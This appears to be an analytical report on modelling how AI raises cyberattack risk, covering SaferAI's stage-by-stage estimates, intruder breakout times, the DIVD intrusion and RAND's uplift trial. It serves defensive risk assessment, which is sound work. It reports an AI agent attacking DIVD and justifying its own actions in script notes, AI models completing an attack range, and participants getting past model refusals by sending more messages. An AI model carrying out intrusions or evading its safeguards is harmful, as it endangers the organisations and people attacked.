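*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities. Its cyber model contains two estimates of how often skilled criminals complete an attack. Multiplying SaferAI's baselines for seven stages gives 0.084. The other estimate, 0.60, comes from the later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's corporate range in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues describe these as estimates of "the same quantity, the full-chain completion rate" and leave the gap as an open question.

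Multiplication alone can't have produced the gap, so the two figures must describe different things. If AISI recorded, for its ten attempts on the range, the share of attempts reaching each stage that passed it, multiplying those shares would give exactly 0.60.

One comes from people without AI and the other from an AI model, so some of the gap could be uplift. But most of it disappears once both estimates cover the same stages:

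| Change to the multiplied estimate | Result | How many times larger 0.60 is |
|---|---|---|
| None: seven stages | 0.084 | 7.2 |
| Add discovery and command and control, which the seven leave out | 0.064 | 9.4 |
| Remove initial access, which the range provides | 0.107 | 5.6 |
| Remove execution, because the range has no antivirus software | 0.213 | 2.8 |
| Remove encryption, because the range ends in data theft | 0.266 | 2.3 |

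Removing execution is the most debatable of these changes. The agent on the range still has to run code on new machines, but SaferAI's low figure for this stage mainly reflects antivirus software and security alerts, which can't stop the agent there.

Several things could explain the remaining factor of 2.3. The model may be better than the criminals at the stages that both estimates cover. It also had the advantage of working on AISI's range, which has no defenders and always has a complete attack route.

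The remaining gap could also be due to chance, because ten attempts are too few to show that it is real. Six successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the true completion rate, which just includes the adjusted chain's prediction of 26.6%. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts, very close to that prediction.

Anterola and colleagues also consider whether the gap arises because SaferAI's figures are for ransomware, while the range has different difficult stages. They varied the probability of success from 50% to 80% for lateral movement and from 70% to 95% for exfiltration, but the product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12. Uncertainty about those two stages therefore can't fully explain the gap.

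The choice between the two figures affects their estimate of the harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview. Of the $67.9 billion in extra annual harm, $18 billion comes from attacks on large companies, for which they use a success rate of 0.60. Using 0.084 would cut that part to about $2.5 billion and the total by almost a quarter. They present all these numbers as illustrations, but 0.60 looks too high here, since large companies have defenders and the attackers would still have to get in.

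A better estimate uses the range result only for the stages it covers and the chain for the rest. For SaferAI's small firm, that means 60% for initial access, 30–60% for everything from privilege escalation to data theft, 80% for encryption and 30% for payment. Multiplying these gives a 4.3–8.6% chance that an attempt ends in a payment. If antivirus software and alerts still stop half of the intruders from running their code, as in the original chain, the chance falls to 2.2–4.3%.

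Compared with the baseline of 1.9%, AI's uplift in this scenario could be from about 1.1 to 4.5, or lower if the firm monitors its network well. Testing whether ordinary antivirus software stops AI agents as often as it stops human intruders would narrow that range considerably. The uplift is at most about 2.3 if the software stops both equally often, and at least about 2.3 if it hardly ever stops AI agents.

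## A full model worked through: SaferAI's nine attack scenarios

The ransomware baselines in the previous section come from one of nine attack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which SaferAI published in December 2025. Besides the chance that an attack succeeds, the study estimates the number of attackers, how often they try and how much damage they do. It then estimates how AI changes each of these, and uses the results to go from separate stages to yearly losses in dollars.

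### From ten gangs to $102 million a year

SaferAI multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. For ransomware against small firms, it starts with about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from larger gangs in return for a share of the ransoms. It assumes that about 200 of these are skilled groups of ten people, and that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size. It then assumes that 40% of the groups attacking such firms both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten groups.

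Each group makes about 200 attempts a year, and 6.4% succeed technically, giving 128 successful attacks in total. The average successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, since 30% of victims pay about $550,000. SaferAI rounds the total cost to $102 million a year.

As a check, SaferAI calculated that if each of the roughly 3,000 affiliates it assumes exist earned as much as these gang members, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. Chainalysis' first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, so the total is at least plausible. The check can't confirm the separate factors, though, because twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same total.

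Some of the inputs are uncertain. For example, SaferAI's other sources found data theft in 83–96% of ransomware cases. Some of those cases may not have involved encryption, but replacing the second 40% with 83% would roughly double the number of gangs and the damage. An error like this mostly cancels out of AI's uplift, because the same baseline is in both the numerator and the denominator, but it still affects any dollar total.

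### Turning a test score into an estimate

SaferAI wanted estimates that an analyst could update for each new AI model, so it tied them to scores on two public benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking exercises, which SaferAI ranks by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. In a typical question, SaferAI asked an expert how likely the gang was to gain administrator rights with an AI that could do every task up to a given difficulty.

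SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on ransomware against small firms, but each still made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again.

This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used only simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 given descriptions of five different security specialists. The simulated experts also estimated the small-firm scenario so that SaferAI could compare their estimates with the humans'.

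SaferAI combines the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random draws used with chain models. Each draw takes all its values from a single expert. This keeps a pessimist's high guesses together, so the results reflect how much the experts disagree.

SaferAI reports results for the best AI available in October 2025 and for a "saturated" level, at which AI can reliably do all the tasks on both benchmarks. To place a real model on this scale, SaferAI added up the difficulty ranks of the tasks it had solved. The best agent on BountyBench had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest, which add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve all 14, although it had actually solved two of them and three much harder ones.

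### Results for the nine scenarios

The table uses the simulated experts' estimates.

| Scenario | What the attacker does | Expected losses with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing | Gets into a mailbox and changes the bank details on an invoice | Up, by the largest ratio of the nine |
| OC2 data breach | Buys passwords, steals data and demands money | Up, although the chance of success doesn't rise |
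| OC2 access broker | Steals passwords through phishing and sells them | Up |
| OC3 denial of service | Floods a bank or retailer with traffic | Up |
| OC3 ransomware, small firm | Steals and encrypts data | Up |
| OC3 ransomware, large firm | Steals and encrypts data | Down |
| OC4 sabotage, regional electricity company | Cuts power to tens of thousands of customers | Up |
| OC4 sabotage, large electricity company | Cuts power to about a million customers | Up |
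| OC5 espionage | Steals weapons designs from a defence contractor | Down |

None of the four factors drove the results in all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought that more attempts would attract police attention and need more infrastructure.

AI's benefit didn't vary consistently with the attacker's skill either. The amateur gained most and the top spies seemed to lose, but the scenarios in between followed no clear order. The nine scenarios can hardly isolate the effect of skill, because the target and method usually change along with the attacker.

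Two pairs of scenarios keep the attacker the same and change only the size of the target, to test whether AI lets attackers take on larger targets. In the ransomware pair, AI helped mainly against small firms. In the sabotage pair, the number of attackers rose more for the large electricity company than for the smaller one, but the number of successful attacks rose less. These results are little evidence that AI lets attackers take on larger targets.

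### Shapley values and the leading stages

SaferAI used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide a change in risk among the factors that caused it. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their chance of success by half, so losses rise from $100 million to $300 million. If we add the new attackers first, they account for $100 million of the rise. If we raise the chance of success first, they account for $150 million. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so $125 million of the rise is attributed to the new attackers and $75 million to the higher chance of success.

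SaferAI applies this to the logarithm of losses, where the order makes no difference and each factor's credit depends only on its own ratio. The new attackers then get 63% of the credit and the better odds 37%. SaferAI scales the credits to add up to 100% in every scenario, counting falls as well as rises. A factor can therefore get a large share of a tiny change. If the chance of success rose by 2% and the other three factors by 1% each, the chance of success would get 40% of the credit for a 5% rise in losses.

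SaferAI also broke down AI's uplift by ATT&CK tactic, but the study reports the results inconsistently. Its summary lists execution, impact and initial access as the tactics with the most uplift, while the detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation.

The list contains these five tactics partly because SaferAI asked about AI's effect only on them in the small-firm scenario, skipping tactics with high baselines. Impact may also get a larger share because it covers both encryption and payment in this scenario.

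The simulated experts' most likely values for small firms show how easily the ranking could change. The shares below are approximate because they are based on those values, whereas SaferAI calculates its shares from averages.

| Step | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | Saturated | Share of change, October 2025 | Share of change, saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% | 16% | 33% |
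| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% | 33% | 25% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% | 14% | 22% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% | 13% | 12% |
| Encryption | 80% | 82% | 84% | 5% | 7% |
| Payment | 30% | 34% | 30% | 19% | −1% |

Together, these changes multiply the chance of being paid by about 1.8 with the AI of October 2025 and 2.1 at the saturated level. With the October 2025 AI, execution contributes most to the increase, followed by payment, even though the simulated experts wrote that AI would hardly affect payment. Initial access contributes most at the saturated level.

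Some of these differences are probably noise. SaferAI asked nobody about AI's effect on exfiltration or discovery, but between the baseline and the AI results, the most likely value for exfiltration rose from 85% to 91% and that for discovery fell from 85% to 81%. Fitting curves to the estimates presumably caused these shifts, and the shift for exfiltration is nearly as large as the apparent gain from AI for lateral movement. The human experts' answers gave another ranking, in which privilege escalation contributed most at the October 2025 level and lateral movement very little.

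### The experts' reasons

The reasons that the experts gave may be more useful than their numbers. These are for ransomware against small firms:

| Step | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | AI that can exploit real flaws could bring success close to 100% | AI helps adapt known exploits, but the gang is already competent and defences remain |
| Execution | AI helps weaker gangs first; established ones need it less | AI can't predict each firm's settings and security tools |
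| Privilege escalation | Depends on the firm's setup, but most small firms' is poor | Good access controls stop the attack however well the attacker chooses a method |
| Lateral movement | AI could automate hours of work, but trial and error may raise alarms | Barriers inside the network stop attackers of any skill |
| Encryption | Strong AI would rarely fail, since most small firms lack good backups or detection | Offline backups and a good response stop it |
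| Payment | AI might find more damaging data, but company policy and professional negotiators matter | The victim's finances, backups and insurance decide |

The simulated experts mainly claimed that segmentation (dividing a network into separate parts), offline backups and the victim's finances limit an attack's success no matter how skilled the attacker is. The human experts agreed that good defences could stop an attack, but thought most small firms didn't have them.

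The share of firms with such barriers matters more than the strength of the barriers. If the 65% baseline for lateral movement means that 35% of firms have networks no intruder can cross, AI can't raise the success rate at all. If only 10% of firms have such networks, AI could raise it to as much as 90%, an uplift of about 1.4. A survey of small firms' networks would therefore help more than another round of expert estimates.

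The victim's finances are a weaker limit on the damage. They limit the ransom a small firm can pay, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the baseline cost of a successful attack. The rest is recovery, which a firm has to pay for whether or not it can afford the ransom.

The simulated experts may also have emphasised defences because of the roles SaferAI assigned them. It gave one specialist a bias towards "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities" and instructed another, a compliance officer, to strongly emphasise how well security controls work.

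### Why the human totals were higher

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' uplift in total losses could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

Modest disagreements can produce a gap this large because the model multiplies the estimates together. If one group's estimates are 6% lower than the other's for each of six probabilities, and 50% lower for each of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, its total is less than a tenth of the other group's.

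A few high estimates may also have raised the human average, which lies above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. If eight experts expected losses to double and the ninth expected them to rise fiftyfold, the average uplift would be more than sevenfold. An analyst should therefore report the median as well.

The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, which they had apparently not noticed, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI. Matching the experts therefore doesn't prove that an estimate is accurate.

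*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for simulated panels because they are cheap, reproducible and fast enough to keep up with new threats. These advantages matter for a study that needs thousands of estimates. But five simulated experts running on one AI model may all make the same mistake, and repeating the exercise would only reproduce it. Giving the panel questions with known answers would be a better test, and SaferAI recommends trying this.

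### When AI seems to make attackers worse

In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell when the attackers used the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled operators and get in their way. That may be true for a while, but operators this skilled would presumably stop using a tool that made them less effective.

A likelier cause is the way the experts' ranges became averages. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses this formula:

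average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline estimate for some quantity ranges from 0 to 80, with a most likely value of 10. The average is 20. A simulated expert then estimates the same quantity with AI, raising the most likely value to 12 but narrowing the range to 5 to 25. The average falls to 13, so AI appears to cut the quantity by 35% even though the most likely value rose.

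SaferAI noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and says this partly explains the falls in the espionage and large-firm ransomware scenarios. Asking the experts for the change from the baseline, instead of a new range, would avoid much of the problem. Until somebody reruns the estimates that way, an analyst shouldn't treat these falls as evidence that AI protects large firms or defence contractors.

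### What the benchmark scores mean now

SaferAI had to match every factor to one of the two benchmarks, and it admits that neither suits lateral movement or ransom negotiation. It chose Cybench for negotiation because the cryptography exercises might indicate how well an AI could encrypt files, but gangs of this kind already rent working ransomware. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the largest uplift of the nine, for phishing, depends on the simulated experts' prior assumptions about AI and email.

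The benchmark scores for October 2025 are also badly out of date. SaferAI used a Cybench score of 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a BountyBench score of 12.5%, from an OpenAI coding agent running o3. The BountyBench leaderboard lacked newer models even then, so SaferAI thought it had probably underestimated what the best AI could do.

AI has improved a great deal since. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. Even if capabilities doubled only every 4.7 months, they would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) also reports that these two models outperformed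 others on expert-level cyber tasks.

These results come from other tests and don't convert into scores on Cybench or BountyBench, but they suggest that today's best models are much closer to SaferAI's saturated level than to its October 2025 level. The simulated experts' reasoning about sabotage suggests this too. They kept their estimates low at the October 2025 level because AI couldn't yet help much with sophisticated exploits, and Epoch AI found clear progress in exploit writing in 2026.

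An analyst working now should therefore start from the saturated estimates. For ransomware against small firms, this raises the simulated experts' estimate of the most likely yearly loss from $103 million to $196 million, with a 90% range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. These are still guesses from 2025 about AI that the experts had never seen in use. The scale also stops at this level, so a model that only just solves every task gets the same estimate as one that is far better.

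SaferAI says it is working on adding other evidence, including cyber range results, transcripts of AI models at work and incident records. The range results would help most with lateral movement, where the current benchmarks are weakest.

### Fixed defences, critics and replies

The models leave out any response by defenders because SaferAI expects attackers to adopt AI faster. They also assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI and that safeguards don't hinder them. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

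Murray and colleagues argue that numerical forecasts are at least easy to check. They say somebody should review a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears. But the check has to allow for slow adoption, so the lack of a clear rise in ransom payments up to mid-2026 doesn't refute SaferAI's estimates. SaferAI has not yet validated its models against data on real incidents.

One critic suggested skipping the stages and asking experts directly how much yearly damage a new AI model would cause. Experts could then allow for effects that the stage-by-stage model leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals and heavy losses pushing firms to improve their defences. The critic added that agreement on narrow questions may only hide disagreement about how to combine the answers.

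SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a broad question lets each expert picture a different attack. Defenders also need to know which stage the damage comes from, and a single total can't show that. The researchers accepted that multiplying the answers might lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain, and that holding defences fixed in the model is a serious weakness.

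The critic has the better argument about total losses, which depend heavily on how criminals and firms react to each other, but SaferAI has the better one about choosing defences. Its researchers want to try both methods on the same scenarios and use the direct answers to see where the stages are unrealistic. They say they haven't yet had the time or money to recruit enough experts.

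## Adding time: how fast intruders move and defenders respond

A chain of success rates leaves out time. An intruder who could complete every stage of an attack may still fail because defenders find and remove them first.

### An intrusion as a race

In the simplest model, both sides start counting when the intruder gets in, and the attacker wins if:

time for the remaining stages < time to detect + time to investigate + time to contain

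Suppose an intruder at the pump firm needs 60 minutes to gain administrator rights, 90 to find and delete the backups and 120 to copy the customer contracts. The firm needs 240 minutes to notice the intruder and cut them off. The attack takes 270 minutes, so it fails with half an hour of work left. If AI cuts the first stage to 10 minutes, the attack takes 220 minutes and succeeds. No stage has become more likely to succeed, so an analyst who compared only the stages' success rates would find no uplift.

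The same saving changes the result only at firms that take between 220 and 270 minutes to respond. It makes no difference at a firm that responds in two hours, which still stops the attack, or at one that takes two days, which would have been too late anyway. An analyst therefore needs the distribution of response times, because an average doesn't show how many firms fall in that range.

One firm's response time can also vary a lot. Suppose somebody at the pump firm watches for alarms from nine to five on weekdays and needs four of those hours to contain an intruder. A two-week attack always fails. A ten-hour attack, about as long as the one Unit 42 investigated, has a 70% chance of succeeding if it starts at a random time, and always succeeds if it starts on a Friday evening. A two-hour attack succeeds whenever it starts.

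Success rates from real incidents already count intruders whom defenders caught in time as failures, so multiplying those rates by the chance of finishing before defenders respond would count those failures twice. AISI's ranges have no defenders, so their completion rates don't have this problem. If an agent finishes 30–60% of networks like the pump firm's and has a 70% chance of finishing in time, it succeeds 21–42% of the time once inside.

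### Breakout time and the 1-10-60 rule

The best-known measure of intruders' speed is breakout time, the time from the first compromised machine to the first move to another one. CrowdStrike introduced it in 2018, and its *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) pairs it with the 1-10-60 rule, a target of detecting an intruder within one minute, investigating within ten and removing or containing the intruder within 60. A team that meets this target can usually deal with one compromised machine instead of a whole network.

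The table compares CrowdStrike's averages with a 60-minute response. The figures for 2018 to 2020 come from FedTech (2019), CrowdStrike's *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020*, and those for 2022 onwards come from Palmer.

| Year of the intrusions | Average breakout time | Time to spare with a 60-minute response |
|---|---|---|
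| 2017 | 1 hour 58 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 2018 | 4 hours 37 minutes | 3 hours 37 minutes |
| 2019 | 9 hours | 8 hours |
| 2020 | 4 hours 28 minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | None (12 minutes late) |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | None (31 minutes late) |

The average more than quadrupled in the first two years before it fell. People often quote only the first figure and the most recent ones, which makes the fall look steady. CrowdStrike attributed the 2018 rise to better security and a larger number of slow-moving groups, and the 2019 rise to a surge in attacks by criminals, who were slower than state hackers. The recent averages cover only criminals. Criminals averaged over nine hours in 2018, so their fall to 29 minutes is much larger than the one people usually quote.

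Some intruders were already faster without AI than the average criminal was in 2025. In CrowdStrike's 2018 data, North Korean state groups averaged 2 hours 20 minutes. Russian state groups were almost eight times as fast, so they took just under 20 minutes.

A team can also respond faster than the average breakout time and still be slower than most intruders. If nine intruders break out in 10 minutes each and the tenth takes 200, the average is 29 minutes. A team that responds in 20 minutes beats that average but is slower than nine of the ten intruders.

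Few organisations came close to meeting the rule. MSSP Alert's *Organizations Need to Address “Breakout Time” CrowdStrike Report Says* describes a 2019 survey in which organisations needed 162 hours on average to detect, investigate and contain an incident. The true average may be longer, since CrowdStrike's *Know Your Attackers* reports that intruders in the cases its investigators handled that year had gone undetected for 95 days on average.

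A firm that needs 162 hours to respond can't stop an intruder before breakout, whether breakout takes nine hours or 29 minutes. It could have stopped a ransomware attack that took two weeks, but not one that takes ten hours. For slow firms, the time to theft or encryption is therefore a more useful measure than breakout time.

### Is breakout time over?

CrowdStrike is moving away from the measure. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said on 1 September 2026 that "breakout time is over". The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds, and Kurtz said he had been wrong to call that machine speed, because it was "human speed with better tools". The company's president, Michael Sentonas, said there was no gap left to measure. Adam Meyers called the 1-10-60 rule "kind of dead", but the company has not agreed on a replacement.

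Defenders still have some time to respond, so "no gap left" is an overstatement. Even the agents in the Argentine intrusion took 17 minutes to steal passwords after switching routes. Software can cut off a machine in far less time, but a person who first has to wake up, read the alert and ask a manager for permission probably can't. Some of that delay is avoidable. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA's December guidance recommends tighter access controls and authorisation in advance.

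### Other measures of speed

**Handoff time** is how long the group that first breaks in takes to pass its access to a second group. Columbus reports that Mandiant's median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes part of the fall to the first group now often installing the second group's malware or connections before handing over. That needs no AI, but it removes hours in which defenders could have acted on the first alarm. An analyst should therefore include the waiting time between stages as well as the stages themselves.

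**Time to data theft** is closer to what a victim cares about. In Unit 42's fastest cases, attackers went from initial access to data theft in 72 minutes, four times faster than a year earlier. This figure is useful for a pessimistic estimate, but it doesn't show how fast an ordinary intruder is.

Microsoft's claim is broader and vaguer. Coker reports Microsoft's conclusion that AI has cut the time needed for data theft, credential discovery and lateral movement from "days to minutes" but has added no new attack methods. The claim includes no median or comparison group, so an analyst can use it for the direction of the change but not its size.

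**Command rates** measure an attacker's activity. Meyers told Columbus that a person at a keyboard issues dozens of commands an hour and an AI agent about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. How much the extra speed helps the attacker depends on how many commands the agent wastes. In an invented example that illustrates this, each command has a 0.2% chance of raising an alarm, and defenders need an hour after the alarm to stop the attack.

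| Intruder | Commands needed | Length of attack | Chance that defenders stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 50 commands an hour | 500 | 10 hours | 59% |
| Efficient agent, 1,500 an hour | 500 | 20 minutes | 0% |
| Wasteful agent, 1,500 an hour | 2,500 | 100 minutes | 86% |

The efficient agent raises as many alarms as the person but finishes before anyone can respond. The wasteful agent is six times as fast as the person but still gets caught more often than the person does. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* describes a real AI-run attack that was "loud" and that existing detection tools caught.

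The agent that attacked Amazon's decoy server in July 2026 was slower than Meyers' figure. The attack took 12 minutes and 42 seconds, and the server logged 94 events, or about 440 an hour. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said the agent could respond in less than half a second. Ninety-four such responses would take under 47 seconds, so most of the time must have been spent on something else, perhaps waiting for commands to finish. Faster models wouldn't shorten that part. A decoy is also meant to attract attackers, so this time is a poor guide to how long an attack on a defended network would take.

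The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre timed an AI agent, ARTEX, attacking an outdated server in a laboratory. The server ran GitLab, a system for storing and managing code. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that ARTEX took it over in 35 minutes for €2. The centre is a public body with no security product to sell, but its result covers only one badly maintained server.

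A campaign can be long even if its steps are fast. The AI-assisted breaches of Mexican government agencies ran from December 2025 to mid-February 2026, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Most of these times come from companies that sell faster defences, and they cover only intrusions that somebody found. Counting only those intrusions can make attackers seem to speed up when they haven't. CrowdStrike's 2018 ranking, for example, included only intrusions in which it had detected lateral movement, so it left out any intruder that defenders stopped on the first machine.

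Suppose ten intruders would break out after 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 minutes, an average of 55. If better defence contains any remaining intruders at 55 minutes, only the five fastest break out, and the average breakout time falls to 30 minutes even though no attacker moved faster. Better defence can also raise the average by slowing intruders down, so its net effect on the average is unclear.

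The timing of the fall is another reason to doubt that AI explains most of it. Criminals became more than six times as fast between 2018 and 2022, going from over nine hours to 84 minutes, before capable chatbots were widely available. From 2022 to 2025 they became about three times as fast again.

The average fell faster in 2025. It had been dropping by about 24% a year since 2022, and another drop of that size would have brought it from 48 minutes to 36, but it reached 29. The earlier trend therefore accounts for about 12 minutes of the 19-minute drop, which leaves about seven for AI and anything else new that year. AI may also have contributed to the earlier trend, so its total share could be more than seven minutes.

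CrowdStrike (2026) says AI accelerated attacks in 2025 but doesn't separate AI's effect from that of other causes, such as the shift to stolen passwords. Meyers told Palmer that very little stops an intruder who has logged in as a legitimate user. Such an intruder may not need to plant malware or gain more rights before moving on, and can be quick without AI.

AI probably explains less than half of the fall up to 2025. Its share could be much larger in 2026, because agent-run intrusions have become far more common. CrowdStrike could test this by comparing agent-run intrusions with others from the same months, matched by how the intruder got in and how well the victim monitored its network.

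### The Dutch case

The volunteer-run Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), the non-profit that AI agents attacked in September 2026, has published what happened and how long it took to respond. On 21 September, attackers used two zero-days in its helpdesk software to hijack sessions, run code and gain full administrator rights. Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, quotes DIVD as saying that this took seconds because of the AI agent. The attackers' scripts also contained notes in which the agent justified its own actions, which is better evidence of AI than the speed. The intruders then reached other services and stole data, including volunteers' email addresses.

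DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes. It then took 19 hours to mount a first response, during which it made a containment plan, and nine more hours to contain the attack. If these periods followed one another, the total was 28 hours and 19 minutes:

| Change | Time until containment |
|---|---|
| None | 28 hours 19 minutes |
| Instant detection | 28 hours |
| First response one hour after detection | 10 hours 19 minutes |
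| Containment one hour after the first response | 20 hours 19 minutes |

Better detection could have saved at most 19 minutes, or about 1% of the total. A faster first response could have saved 18 hours, but the intruders would still have had administrator rights for more than ten hours. DIVD credits its response team and network segmentation with stopping them from going deeper. Segmentation has an advantage against fast intruders because it is already in place when they arrive.

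Muncaster writes that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September, which would mean detection took about three days. But the website of DIVD's incident team, DIVD CSIRT, lists the case as starting on 22 September, so the 24th is more likely the day DIVD announced it.

DIVD's volunteers had to gather in person, so a company with a staffed security team should respond faster, but the pump firm may not on a weekend. In a SANS training scenario with the same weakness, the alarms work but arrive over a weekend with the wrong priority, and nobody contacts the person on call.

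Investigation can also take a long time, but AI may shorten it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company, which hosts AI models, used AI to reconstruct an intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

### Do separate stages still make sense?

Separate estimates for each stage may seem pointless if agents can run several stages at once and finish others in seconds. A defender can't respond between two stages half a second apart, and an analyst may not be able to tell where one ended and the next began.

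When jobs run in parallel, an analyst can't just add up their times. In the first example, AI had cut the attack on the pump firm to 220 minutes. If one agent deletes the backups while another copies the contracts, the attack takes 130 minutes, because gaining administrator rights takes 10 and copying, the slower of the two remaining jobs, takes 120. Copying is now the bottleneck, so deleting the backups faster would save the attacker no time, although it would have when the jobs ran one after the other.

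The analyst can see this only by keeping the stages separate and noting which depend on which. Both jobs at the pump firm still have to wait for administrator rights, however many agents the attacker runs. Defences also affect some stages more than others, which a single speed for the whole attack would hide. At DIVD, the intruders gained full control of one system within seconds, but segmentation limited how far they could spread.

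When estimating time, the analyst can merge steps that happen too fast for a defender to act between them, such as DIVD's session hijacking, code execution and privilege escalation. These steps should stay separate in the estimate of success, because the attackers combined two flaws, and fixing either one might have stopped them.

For each stage on the timing list, the analyst should add:

- the stages that have to finish before it can start
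- the shortest and longest time the attacker is likely to need, including any wait beforehand
- the first sign of it that defenders could notice
- the person or system that could stop it, and how long that would take during the day, at night and at weekends.

If a stage takes seconds and only a person can stop it, the estimate should assume that the response will come too late.

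## Repeating the analysis for unskilled criminals and state operators

SaferAI's nine scenarios covered attackers from an amateur to top spies and showed no consistent pattern by skill. This is partly because a novice lacks skill at nearly every stage, while a state team has the skill but may lack staff, secrecy or a way into well-defended targets.

### One tool, two attackers

In this invented example, a novice and a state team use the same AI agent against similar firms.

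| Stage | Novice without AI | Novice with AI | State team without AI | State team with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | 10% | 40% | 80% | 85% |
| Gain administrator rights | 10% | 50% | 90% | 92% |
| Reach the data | 20% | 50% | 90% | 92% |
| All three | 0.2% | 10% | 65% | 72% |

The novice's overall chance rises fiftyfold, while the state team's rises by only about 11%. Even a perfect tool could raise the state team's chance by at most about half, because its headroom across all three stages is about 1.5. The gains are closer in percentage points, at about ten for the novice and seven for the state team.

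Even with AI, novices fail nine times out of ten, but they far outnumber state teams. If 1,000 novices each try once, AI raises the number of successes from two to 100.

The state team gains mainly from the labour it saves. Suppose it has 1,000 working days a year and spends 100 on each target. It can attack ten targets, and it succeeds against six or seven. If AI cuts the work to 25 days per target, it can attack 40 and succeed against about 29. The team gets this full increase only if 40 organisations hold something the state wants. If only 12 do, its successes rise to eight or nine.

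The need for secrecy can reverse the result. A team of spies that has to stay in the network for a year must also complete a fourth stage, remaining unnoticed. If the team manages this 50% of the time without AI and a noisy AI agent lowers that to 40%, the overall chance of success falls from 32% to 29%. A careful team would keep the agent off the target's network and use AI for work on its own machines, such as preparing tools and reading stolen documents.

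### RAND's trial with 157 people

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI and half did not. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. They included three attack chains to complete from start to finish.

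AI's effect on completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

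A trial of this size could easily have missed a useful gain. If about half the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them, and the 18-point gain has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The margin on the 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would be nearly 30 points. The result is therefore equally weak evidence that AI helps novices more than technical participants and that it doesn't help novices.

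Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which is the most interesting result for an analysis by stage. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Help at the start can raise the completion rate without any help later. For example, if AI raises the share of novices who pass the first question from 40% to 70%, and half of those who pass go on to finish in both cases, completion rises from 20% to 35%. But AI may also have helped weaker participants get past the start, and they would be less likely to finish unaided. AI could therefore have helped on the later questions even if the success rate there stayed the same.

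Safeguards also slowed some participants. Half of those with AI met a refusal, and 40% of that group needed at least three more messages to get past it. Attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed would avoid this delay.

### The same challenges with newer AI

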